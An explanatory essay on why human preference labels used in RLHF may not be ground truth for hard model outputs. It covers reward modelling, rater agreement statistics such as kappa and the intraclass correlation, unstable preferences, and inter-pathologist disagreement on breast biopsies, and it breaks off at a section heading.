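# When human preference labels are not ground truth for hard model outputs

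## What a preference label records, and what would make it wrong

A preference label records that a person judged one output of an AI model better than another. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these labels, train their models to produce the kind of output that people chose, and often collect new labels to test whether the training worked. They usually treat the labels as ground truth, meaning the fact about which output is better. This is reasonable when the rater, the person making the choice, can tell which output is better, but less so for a long factual report or a plan for an experiment, where it matters what the label recorded.

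Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the most sugar an adult should eat in a day. Answer A says in one sentence that the World Health Organization recommends keeping free sugars below a tenth of daily energy, about 50 grams for someone who eats 2,000 calories. Answer B runs to three paragraphs, offers tips for cutting down, and wrongly attributes the American Heart Association's limits of 36 grams for men and 25 for women to the World Health Organization. A rater spends a minute or two on the pair and picks B. The dataset records the question, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for it.

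### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to shape a model's behaviour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied an early version to language models at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a model closely related to the first ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

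Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs, which the team used to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise its score from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. No person looked at the answers in this last step, so the scores depended on what the reward model had learned from the contractors' choices.

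The link between choices and scores is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If rA and rB are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The predicted probability that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the gap between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training uses the same formula to fit rewards to raters' choices. The reward model assigns a reward to each answer, the formula turns the gap into a probability for the rater's actual choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1. If 73 raters in 100 choose B, the average loss is smallest when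 B's reward is about 1 above A's.

The reward gap is the log odds that a rater from this pool will pick one answer over the other, and it measures quality only as far as the raters' choices do. The calculation does not involve the World Health Organization.

The same 73% can arise in different ways. Perhaps 46 raters in 100 know something that decides the matter, and the other 54 guess, half of them each way. Perhaps 73 want practical tips, 27 want a short answer, and all of them would make the same choice again. Or the raters may have no strong preference, and each would pick B about three times in four, depending on what they happened to notice. The reward model receives the same data in every case and learns the same gap.

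Labels also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A careful rater who spotted the misattributed sugar limit could reasonably choose B for training and A in the evaluation. The contractors also hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

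They also measured success mainly by preference. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose labels trained it, since the model may have learned their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore brought in separate contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on quirks of the original 40 contractors, but it is no evidence against a mistake that both groups would make.

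### Ground truth and what stands in for it

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that labelling is measurement and that researchers should hold it to the same standards as other measurement. They define ground truth as the true value of the concept a label is meant to measure, and add that for a given item it may be unknown or contested, or may not exist as a single value. A team that had the ground truth for every item would have no reason to pay raters, so most teams can only compare labels with a substitute, often the judgement of experts. Machine-learning researchers call these expert judgements gold labels. Medical researchers call the best available judgement in place of ground truth a reference standard, which is a better term because it does not suggest that the standard is the truth.

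Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE* to test how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. It uses 92 pairs of proposals, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. For tasks this hard to verify, they write, "we have to use human judgment as ground truth". The best model matched the researchers 60% of the time. The model could have been right and the researchers wrong on some of the mismatched pairs, but the test cannot identify those pairs. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) note in *TasteVal* that TASTE scores models against expert preferences and not against realised outcomes. In their own benchmark, a model designs experiments, another AI agent runs them, and the score depends on how well the resulting system performs on test data.

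In measurement theory, reliability is how closely repeated judgements of the same item match, either between raters or for one rater over time. Validity is how well a judgement measures what it ought to measure. High reliability does not guarantee validity, since ten raters can all agree that answer B's figures come from the World Health Organization and all be wrong. Low reliability does limit validity, since a rater who picks A today and B tomorrow cannot be right both times. Few papers report whether raters repeated their own judgements. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 did.

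### A fact exists and the rater misses it

A label is most plainly wrong when one answer is better and the rater cannot tell. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this with pairs of long factual answers, which were similar in style and quality because the same model had written both. One answer in each pair had one to three wrong names, numbers or dates planted in it. Excluding ties, three raters chose the answer without the planted errors 76.83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Almost one label in four was therefore wrong, even though a patient person could have found the errors by looking up the facts.

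Ordinary users also miss such errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title attributed to a real author. One was a misattributed recommendation on daily sugar, much like the one in answer B. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. But whether a rater notices an error depends as much on the rater as on the answer. One user who knew Italian comics well pressed the model until it made something up, and caught it.

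### Competent people want different things

Many outputs contain little that a labeler could get factually wrong. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts described by Ouyang and colleagues, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. One of their sample prompts asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. Two sensible readers can prefer different versions of that story, and each label can accurately record its reader's preference. A label like this is wrong only if someone treats it as showing which version is better for everybody. Collecting more labels gives a more exact estimate of how many people like each version, but it doesn't establish which one is better for everybody.

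Most real disagreements mix questions of fact with questions of value. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) describes scoring a proposal as partly a matter of estimating the chance that the project will succeed and the value of that success. The chance of success is a matter of fact, though an uncertain one, while the value depends partly on what the reviewer cares about. Reviewers often disagree sharply, and a reader can't tell from a single score which of the two they disagree about. Factual mistakes can also look just like differences in taste once they are recorded as labels. For example, one user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

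Raters may also interpret the same question differently without knowing it. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Harvey and colleagues insist on tracing a bad label to its source because the remedies differ. A rater who ignored the instructions needs training, vague instructions need rewriting, and an item that lacks necessary information needs reworking or removal. Managers who blame every disagreement on careless raters sometimes refuse to pay large numbers of them, which is unfair and leaves the vague instructions unfixed.

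### The question produced the preference

A rater may also have had no preference until asked for one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem that social scientists have studied for sixty years. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart, because they had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so describing the same treatment as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" leads to different choices.

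According to Ghafouri and colleagues, RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the signal. Other researchers have mostly challenged the last assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt the first two, but they accept that labels probably mean what developers think they mean when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and use an interface that does not bias them, especially when one answer is clearly better.

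One classification divides responses into four types. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no preference but answers to get the task done. A constructed preference is real in the moment but shifts with wording and context. A measurement artefact comes from the measurement process, for example from misreading. A genuine preference stays the same when the question is asked again later or in different words.

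The researchers' evidence comes from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person sometimes rated the same or very similar material more than once. One rater in PRISM scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" and the chatbot's stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers suggest that the reply looked balanced on one day and evasive on the other. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater scored a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and the same request in different words at 0.

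It is harder to say how common these cases are. The researchers drew 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because the cases were selected for inconsistency, those shares don't apply to ratings in general. The classification also depends on the content of the exchange, since a swing in scores for a greeting counts as a non-attitude largely because a greeting gives nobody a reason to care. PluriHarms gives a better idea of frequency. When two requests meant the same thing, 71% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

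These are also scores on a 100-point scale, while RLHF mostly relies on comparisons. A rater whose scores vary may still choose the same answer from a pair every time. Ziegler and colleagues asked for comparisons partly because people in their early experiments struggled to give consistent absolute numbers. The evidence shows that some recorded judgements reflect little stable opinion, but it probably overstates the problem for choices between two concrete answers.

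Inconsistent ratings can change the majority label instead of canceling out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters judged requests more harmful, by about 13 points on average. The more consistent raters are not necessarily right. A person who scores everything near 100 is very consistent, and raters like this could explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

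### Hard to produce and hard to judge

An output that took great skill to make may still be easy for a rater to check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares the effort of making and checking across several examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. The sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to work out. A new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose but years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare a programmer from reading someone else's code line by line.

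Mathematicians have taken automated checking furthest. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) notes that they already run AI-written proofs through Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs a preference label to find out whether it is correct, even if the proof is far beyond most human readers. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, and they may prefer one valid proof to another for its clarity.

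A research proposal is nearly the opposite, since it takes up a page or two and any graduate student in the field can read it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers whose experiments had already shown which idea won on more benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers to predict the winners of 45 pairs, with five researchers per pair and about nine minutes per judgement. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the result doesn't establish that experts do no better than chance, but they were clearly unreliable. Individual researchers sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. A language model trained on the outcomes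 of earlier pairs picked the winner in 64.4% of the same pairs, and in 77% of the full set of 1,585. This suggests that the descriptions contained usable clues that the experts mostly missed.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, spending about 100 hours apiece. Reviewers who saw only the proposals had rated the AI-generated ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, against 4.8 for those of human experts. After the work was complete, blind reviewers gave the AI ideas 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The AI ideas' steeper fall is statistically significant, but the final difference between the two groups is not. The later scores are still a reference standard rather than ground truth, because they are also reviewers' opinions. But they are better informed, and they no longer put the AI ideas ahead, although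 those ideas would have won a preference label at the proposal stage.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for these differences, building on a distinction from Leike's *Musings on the Alignment Problem* (2024). A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Working out the implications of a research paper is fuzzy. So is deciding whether a picture shows a bus, which almost anyone can do at a glance without being able to write down the rule. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned only with fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that people's judgement of whether an output is correct is "systematically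 flawed". Their main example is deciding how much a set of safety tests reveals about an AI system's behaviour in real use.

*Benchmarking Real Work* divides fuzziness further into unclear goals and clear goals whose achievement is hard to check. The bear story has an unclear goal. Wen and colleagues' pairs had a clear one, but the experts still failed. Raters can also fail on crisp questions, as they did with the planted errors. A hard output is therefore one whose quality the available raters cannot reliably judge, regardless of how difficult it was to produce. Answer B is hard for a rater with one minute and no search engine, but easy for a dietitian.

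The word "systematically" matters in Bowkis and colleagues' definition because random errors tend to cancel. If forty raters misjudge an output in different directions, the majority may well be right. But if all forty trust the same wrong attribution, the error is systematic, and another four hundred labels from similar raters will only reinforce it in the reward model.

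## What agreement between raters shows about accuracy

Two people can label the same pair of outputs even when nobody knows which output is better, so agreement is often the only check a team can run on its labels. The contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72 to 77% of the time (cited in Caban, 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*). If every pair has a better output, this figure limits how often the contractors could have been right, because at least one person is wrong in each disagreement. It doesn't set a minimum, because they may have agreed on the worse output.

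### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but chance agreement can inflate it. Two raters who each mark 95% of outputs "safe" at random, without reading them, will still agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05²).

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement Pe that the raters would reach if each kept the same mix of labels but handed them out at random:

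κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative number.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) includes a real case small enough to work out by hand. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs for an abnormality and decided whether each eye was good enough for the dog to breed.

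| | Examiner 2: yes | Examiner 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: yes | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The two raters agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, so the observed agreement (Po) is 0.883. If they had passed the same numbers of eyes at random, they would be expected to both pass 85.4% of eyes (58/60 × 53/60) and both fail 0.4% (2/60 × 7/60). The agreement expected by chance (Pe) is therefore 0.858, and kappa is (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or 0.18. This counts as "slight" or "poor" agreement, depending on the scale.

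Kowalska and colleagues then changed the mix of labels but kept the seven disagreements. With 27 eyes that both examiners passed and 26 that both failed, agreement is still 53 out of 60, but chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.77. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. But a lopsided mix does not always produce a low kappa. The examiners also passed about nine in ten of the right eyes, yet they disagreed on only one of the 58, and kappa was 0.91.

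The kappa of 0.18 reflects real disagreement about which eyes failed. At least one examiner failed each of eight left eyes, and the examiners agreed on only one of those. For catching severe cases, that is more informative than the 88% agreement. But eight eyes are not much evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.02 to 0.38.

Kappa can also change while the raters' accuracy stays the same. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for pairs of evaluators with fixed accuracy, and the paradox of high agreement with low kappa becomes visible once more than 60% of items belong to one category. Suppose two raters are each right 90% of the time on both positive and negative items, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of items regardless of how many are positive, but kappa is 0.64 if half the items are positive and 0.25 if 95% are.

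When people label text, chance-corrected agreement is regularly low despite high raw agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), coders agreed more than 85% of the time in four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, yet their chance-corrected agreement was below 0.45. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for one set of ratings, although the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

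Preference labels mostly avoid the problem of high chance agreement. If the interface shows the two answers in random order, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. The InstructGPT contractors' agreement of 72 to 77% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.44 to 0.54. Random ordering doesn't balance labels such as "harmful", or quality scores when most outputs get a 4 or a 5, so chance agreement on those can be much higher.

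### Matching the statistic to the design

Cohen's kappa assumes that the same two people label every item. Companies that collect preference labels usually spread the work over a pool of raters, so they need a different measure of agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews the alternatives.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Different people can label different items, as long as each item gets the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters, even when some labels are missing. It also lets the analyst decide how much each disagreement counts. With squared differences on a five-point scale, a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5, whereas ordinary kappa counts them equally.

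Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure agreement on numerical scores. *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* gives its basic form as σb² / (σb² + σw²), where σb² is the variance between items and σw² is the variance between raters scoring the same item.

| Statistic | Formula | Rating design it suits |
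|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | matching labels / all items | Two raters and simple categories, as a baseline beside a corrected figure |
| Cohen's kappa | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) | The same two raters label every item, with unordered categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | the same, with Pe from all raters' labels pooled | Three or more labels per item, always the same number; raters may change |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Do / De | Any number of raters, gaps in the data, categories or scales |
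| Intraclass correlation | σb² / (σb² + σw²) | Numerical scores |

Some versions of the ICC measure the reliability of a single rater and others measure the reliability of an average, so readers need to know which one a paper reports. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) lists a study of 8,329 grant proposals in which the ICC was 0.26 for a single reviewer and 0.50 for the average of the two or three reviewers that most proposals had. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the 0.50 would make individual reviewers look more reliable than they were.

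### What evaluation papers report

Caban's survey covers 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, mostly on evaluating AI agents and using AI models as judges. Caban counts 26 that report no chance-corrected statistic. Another five, including the InstructGPT paper, report only percent agreement, which is not corrected for chance, so strictly speaking 31 papers lack such a statistic.

Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, including a group of benchmarks that software marks, so these proportions do not carry over to the field as a whole. Five of the 26 papers ran no rating study. One of them is James's guide to agreement statistics, which had no labels of its own. Others, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, mark answers by running tests on the code, so there is no agreement between raters to measure.

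The coding has limits too. Caban coded every paper, and three language models then did the same independently. The four agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (alpha 0.834) but much less well on whether the statistic suited the design (0.536). About 8 to 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence do not appear in the papers. The count of 26 is more reliable than Caban's claim that about 80% of the papers use an unsuitable, incomplete or missing statistic. That claim depends on the judgements that the four coders agreed on less, and their own estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

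A paper that reports the right coefficient still leaves open how often its raters were right.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and two raters each pick the correct one with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². They agree in either case, so

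agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Raters who are right 90% of the time therefore agree 82% of the time. To go from agreement back to accuracy, one solves for p:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

By this formula, the InstructGPT contractors' 72 to 77% agreement implies that they were right 83 to 87% of the time. But raters who were right only 13 to 17% of the time would agree just as often, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the agreement rate unchanged. Choosing the higher range assumes that the raters do better than chance, which is in doubt for hard outputs.

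Agreement is also an insensitive measure of accuracy when raters are close to chance. When both labels are equally common, kappa equals (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a rater is right. Raters who are right 55% of the time therefore have a kappa of only 0.01 and agree 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A team would need about 40,000 pairs with two labels each to distinguish 50.5% from 50% with 95% confidence. If it knew the correct answers and could count how many labels were right, it would need only about 400 labels.

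The ceiling on accuracy is more reliable, since it does not assume that raters make mistakes independently. When two raters disagree on a two-way question with a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 28% of items, their average error rate must be at least 14%. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) uses a similar method from an earlier paper by Smyth to find the least possible error in images marked up by several people. For the InstructGPT contractors, the ceiling is between 86 and 88.5%, provided that every pair had a better answer, which is doubtful for creative writing.

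### Easy items can hide hard ones

The formula assumes every item is equally difficult. Suppose instead that raters are right 95% of the time on half the items and 55% of the time on the other half.

| | True accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Hard half | 55% | 50.5% | 55% |
| All items | 75% | 70.5% | 82% |

The pooled agreement of 70.5% suggests an accuracy of 82%, which is seven points too high. A team that applied this estimate to its hard outputs would overestimate the accuracy of those labels by 27 points. The pooled estimate is too high whenever difficulty varies and the other assumptions hold, because agreement depends on the square of the distance between accuracy and chance. Items on which raters are nearly always right therefore raise agreement by more than items near chance lower it.

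Reporting agreement separately for easy and hard items solves the problem only if the team can sort the items without using the labels. If the team calls an item easy whenever the raters agreed on it, it would count many hard items as easy, because raters who guess agree half the time.

### Raters can agree for the wrong reason

Agreement is a worse guide to accuracy when raters share mistakes than when items vary in difficulty. Suppose two raters rely on the same cue, such as a confident tone, to choose between two answers. Each independently picks the answer the cue favours 90% of the time, but the cue favours the better answer on only 40% of items. The raters agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, but each is right on only 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%.

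The formula would put their accuracy at 90%. Correcting for chance does not help. If the cue favours each position equally often, kappa is 0.64, which researchers commonly call "substantial" agreement. Kappa corrects for matches that come from luck, but these raters match because they both rely on the same wrong cue. Two careful raters who were right 90% of the time would produce the same pattern of matches and mismatches, so no agreement statistic can distinguish the two pairs.

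A manager can deliberately make raters agree almost every time by telling them to choose the longer answer. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement in this way, and that tight deadlines may do the same by pushing people towards quick, superficial judgements. Caban gives an extreme example from automatic marking. A program that checks answers about the capital of France by searching for the word "Paris" is perfectly reliable, but it will wrongly accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

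Checking whether raters who agree are also correct requires information from outside the labels, usually obtained by mixing in some items whose answers are already known. The study of planted errors could measure accuracy because the researchers knew where the errors were. Adding more raters, even experts, does not help if they follow the same cue as the existing raters.

### Low agreement does not prove that raters are bad

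A coefficient can be low simply because the outputs are very similar, so a low value doesn't prove that the raters are incompetent. The ICC is the share of the total variance in ratings that comes from differences between items. Suppose raters differ over the same item with a variance of 1, and the items vary in quality with a variance of 3. The ICC is then 3/4, or 0.75. If someone removes the worst items and the variance between items falls to 0.2, the ICC falls to 0.17, although the raters are exactly as precise as before. Statisticians call this restricted range.

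A mock review of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded found an inter-rater reliability of zero, and later writers cited it as evidence of "complete arbitrariness" in peer review. Erosheva and colleagues analyzed two sets of real applications, one of 72 proposals and one of 2,076, that included the weak ones. Reliability was above 0.6 in both sets over the full range of proposals, but estimates of zero became quite likely when they kept only a top slice. They also showed that with only a few reviewers per proposal, the estimate can be zero even if the true value is higher.

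The effect can also make raters look more reliable than they are. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, Zhang (2026) had nine experts score 60 answers to questions about sitting too much at work, 20 each from a specialised chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot and standard health materials. The ICC was an excellent 0.93. But the sources' average scores were clearly different (5.06, 4.47 and 4.15 out of 6), while answers from the same source scored almost alike, and the ICC within each source was lower. The 0.93 mostly reflects the experts' ability to tell the sources apart, so it would be a poor guide to how well they could choose between two answers from the same chatbot.

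Agreement coefficients can be negative even when raters give similar scores. In Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, two experts rated 21 AI-written analyses of lung cancer data on a seven-point scale. Their scores differed by only 0.67 points on average, yet the ICC was −0.15. The ICC is a ratio of variances, so its true value cannot be negative, but the usual estimate subtracts the raters' noise from the spread between items and can fall below zero when the sample is small and the spread is narrow. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports the same pattern with two AI models as raters, because most scores were close to the top of the scale. So the alpha of −0.203 among three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies about mental health does not by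 itself show that they rated poorly.

None of this makes noisy scores usable. The company behind Yao and colleagues' study was testing its own add-on for AI agents, which raised the experts' average score by 0.39 points. That is less than the typical gap between the two experts, and the researchers sensibly treat it as a reason to run a larger study. Attributing low agreement to restricted range also does little to help a funder whose remaining proposals are all good, because reviewers who can spot the worst applications may be no help in choosing among the best.

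AI developers are often in the same position, since they tend to compare a new model with the one it will replace. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank long reports that AI systems had written to answer research questions. The experts took 45 to 50 minutes over each set of three reports and could declare ties. Two experts gave the same verdict 73.1% of the time when the reports came from the best and worst of six systems, and 55.3% of the time when they came from the two best. Part of this gap is circular, because the experts' own rankings determined which systems counted as best and worst, but it is consistent with close calls being harder.

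The treatment of ties made an even bigger difference. Across all six systems, the experts agreed 55.0% of the time if cases where one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner counted as disagreements. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit in those cases raises agreement to 82.9%. That figure can't be quite right, since half credit on the remaining 45% would bring agreement to at most 77.5%, but a more lenient rule clearly raises measured agreement.

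Low agreement between raters on a hard output can mean that the two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better and the raters cannot tell. The labels look the same in both cases. When AI researchers tried to predict which of two ideas would do better in experiments, they agreed little more than they would have by guessing, and only the experiments showed that the ideas were not equally good.

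## How diagnostic agreement falls on difficult cases

For decades, doctors have measured how much they agree about the same patients, under better conditions than most people who rate AI outputs have. Pathologists and psychiatrists train for years and use written diagnostic categories, and a wrong label can lead to needless surgery or a missed cancer. For some diseases, a later event such as a new tumour also provides a check independent of opinion. If agreement still falls on hard cases, careless or unqualified raters cannot fully explain it.

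### 115 pathologists and 240 biopsies

In 2015, a team led by Joann Elmore of the University of Washington published the B-Path study, which tested how practising pathologists diagnose breast biopsies by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. The study sorted the diagnoses into four categories. Benign tissue is harmless. Atypia means that some cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells fill the milk ducts but have not spread beyond them. In invasive cancer, the abnormal cells have spread beyond the ducts.

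The team took 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, with extra cases of atypia and DCIS. Each of 115 pathologists from eight states read 60 of them, with one slide per case and no time limit, for a total of 6,900 readings. Three internationally known specialists set the consensus reference standard by reading every slide independently and then settling their differences in four day-long meetings.

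| Panel's diagnosis | Cases | Readings that matched | Read as less serious | Read as more serious | Panel members' own first readings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 72 | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

Overall, 75.3% of readings matched the panel. The panel's three specialists had all agreed on only 75% of the cases before discussing them. Their individual first readings matched the final consensus 90.3% of the time, but that figure is biased in their favor because each of them helped decide the consensus.

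The participants also rated each case's difficulty. They matched the panel on 81% of the readings they called easier and 62% of those they called harder, and they disagreed with it more often when their confidence was low. They gave these ratings before learning the panel's diagnosis, so no case was called easy because people agreed on it. Another 93 pathologists read the same cases as digital images. They matched the panel slightly less often in every category, and agreement was again by far the lowest for atypia, at 43%.

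Agreement with the panel varied much less between groups of pathologists than between types of case. The rates for invasive cancer and atypia were 48 points apart. Pathologists who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel on 80% of readings, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five, though only nine people were in the busier group. Those with a primary academic post reached 81%, against 74% for those with no academic affiliation. Pathologists in larger practices scored about four points higher than those in smaller ones. The 27 participants who had specialist training in breast pathology, or whose colleagues considered them experts, scored 79% against 74% for the rest, a gap that could be due to chance.

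### What the panel can and cannot establish

According to a trade-press discussion, CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, the study upset many pathologists because it seemed to suggest that nearly a quarter of their readings might be wrong. That interpretation of the figure has two problems.

Measured agreement depends on the mix of cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but only about 4 to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. Elmore's team later reweighted the results to match the cases found in American women in their fifties. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports that a panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses on that mix. The rate was higher than on the test set because the average case was easier.

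The same reweighting makes a diagnosis of atypia look less reliable. The panel would consider 53.6% of readers' atypia diagnoses too serious and 8.6% not serious enough, and would confirm about 38%. The 48% in the table is a different measure, the share of the panel's atypia cases that readers also called atypia. The 38% is lower because benign biopsies are so common that even a low rate of overcalling them produces many doubtful diagnoses of atypia. Medical Xpress' *Pathologists often disagree on breast biopsy results when diagnosing DCIS* (2016) reports that about one woman in five diagnosed with DCIS would have her slide downgraded to atypia or benign.

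Calling a mismatch an error also assumes the panel was right. Elmore's team acknowledged that they had no evidence that the panel's classifications predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did. The 75.3% therefore measures agreement with the panel. In 17 cases the panel had initially been divided and its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. When the team substituted the participants' diagnosis in those cases, or dropped the cases altogether, the results barely changed. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on who was right about those 17 cases, but these checks can't establish who was. The participants also worked from a single slide per case, whereas in a clinic they could have asked for more slides, extra stains or a colleague's opinion.

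Researchers can sometimes test labels against what happened to patients, though it takes years. Groen, Hudecek and colleagues (2020), in *Prognostic value of histopathological DCIS features*, had 38 raters score DCIS slides from Dutch women diagnosed between 1993 and 2004, with about 14 scores per slide. The raters agreed poorly on grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34). Even so, among women who had surgery without radiotherapy, those whose slides most raters put in the highest grade developed invasive cancer in the same breast at about 2.6 times the rate of the others. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 5.14), but it suggests that labels can contain information about an outcome even when individual raters often disagree. The test is indirect, because surgeons had already removed the original lesions and half of the later cancers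 took more than five years to appear.

### Lines drawn across a continuum

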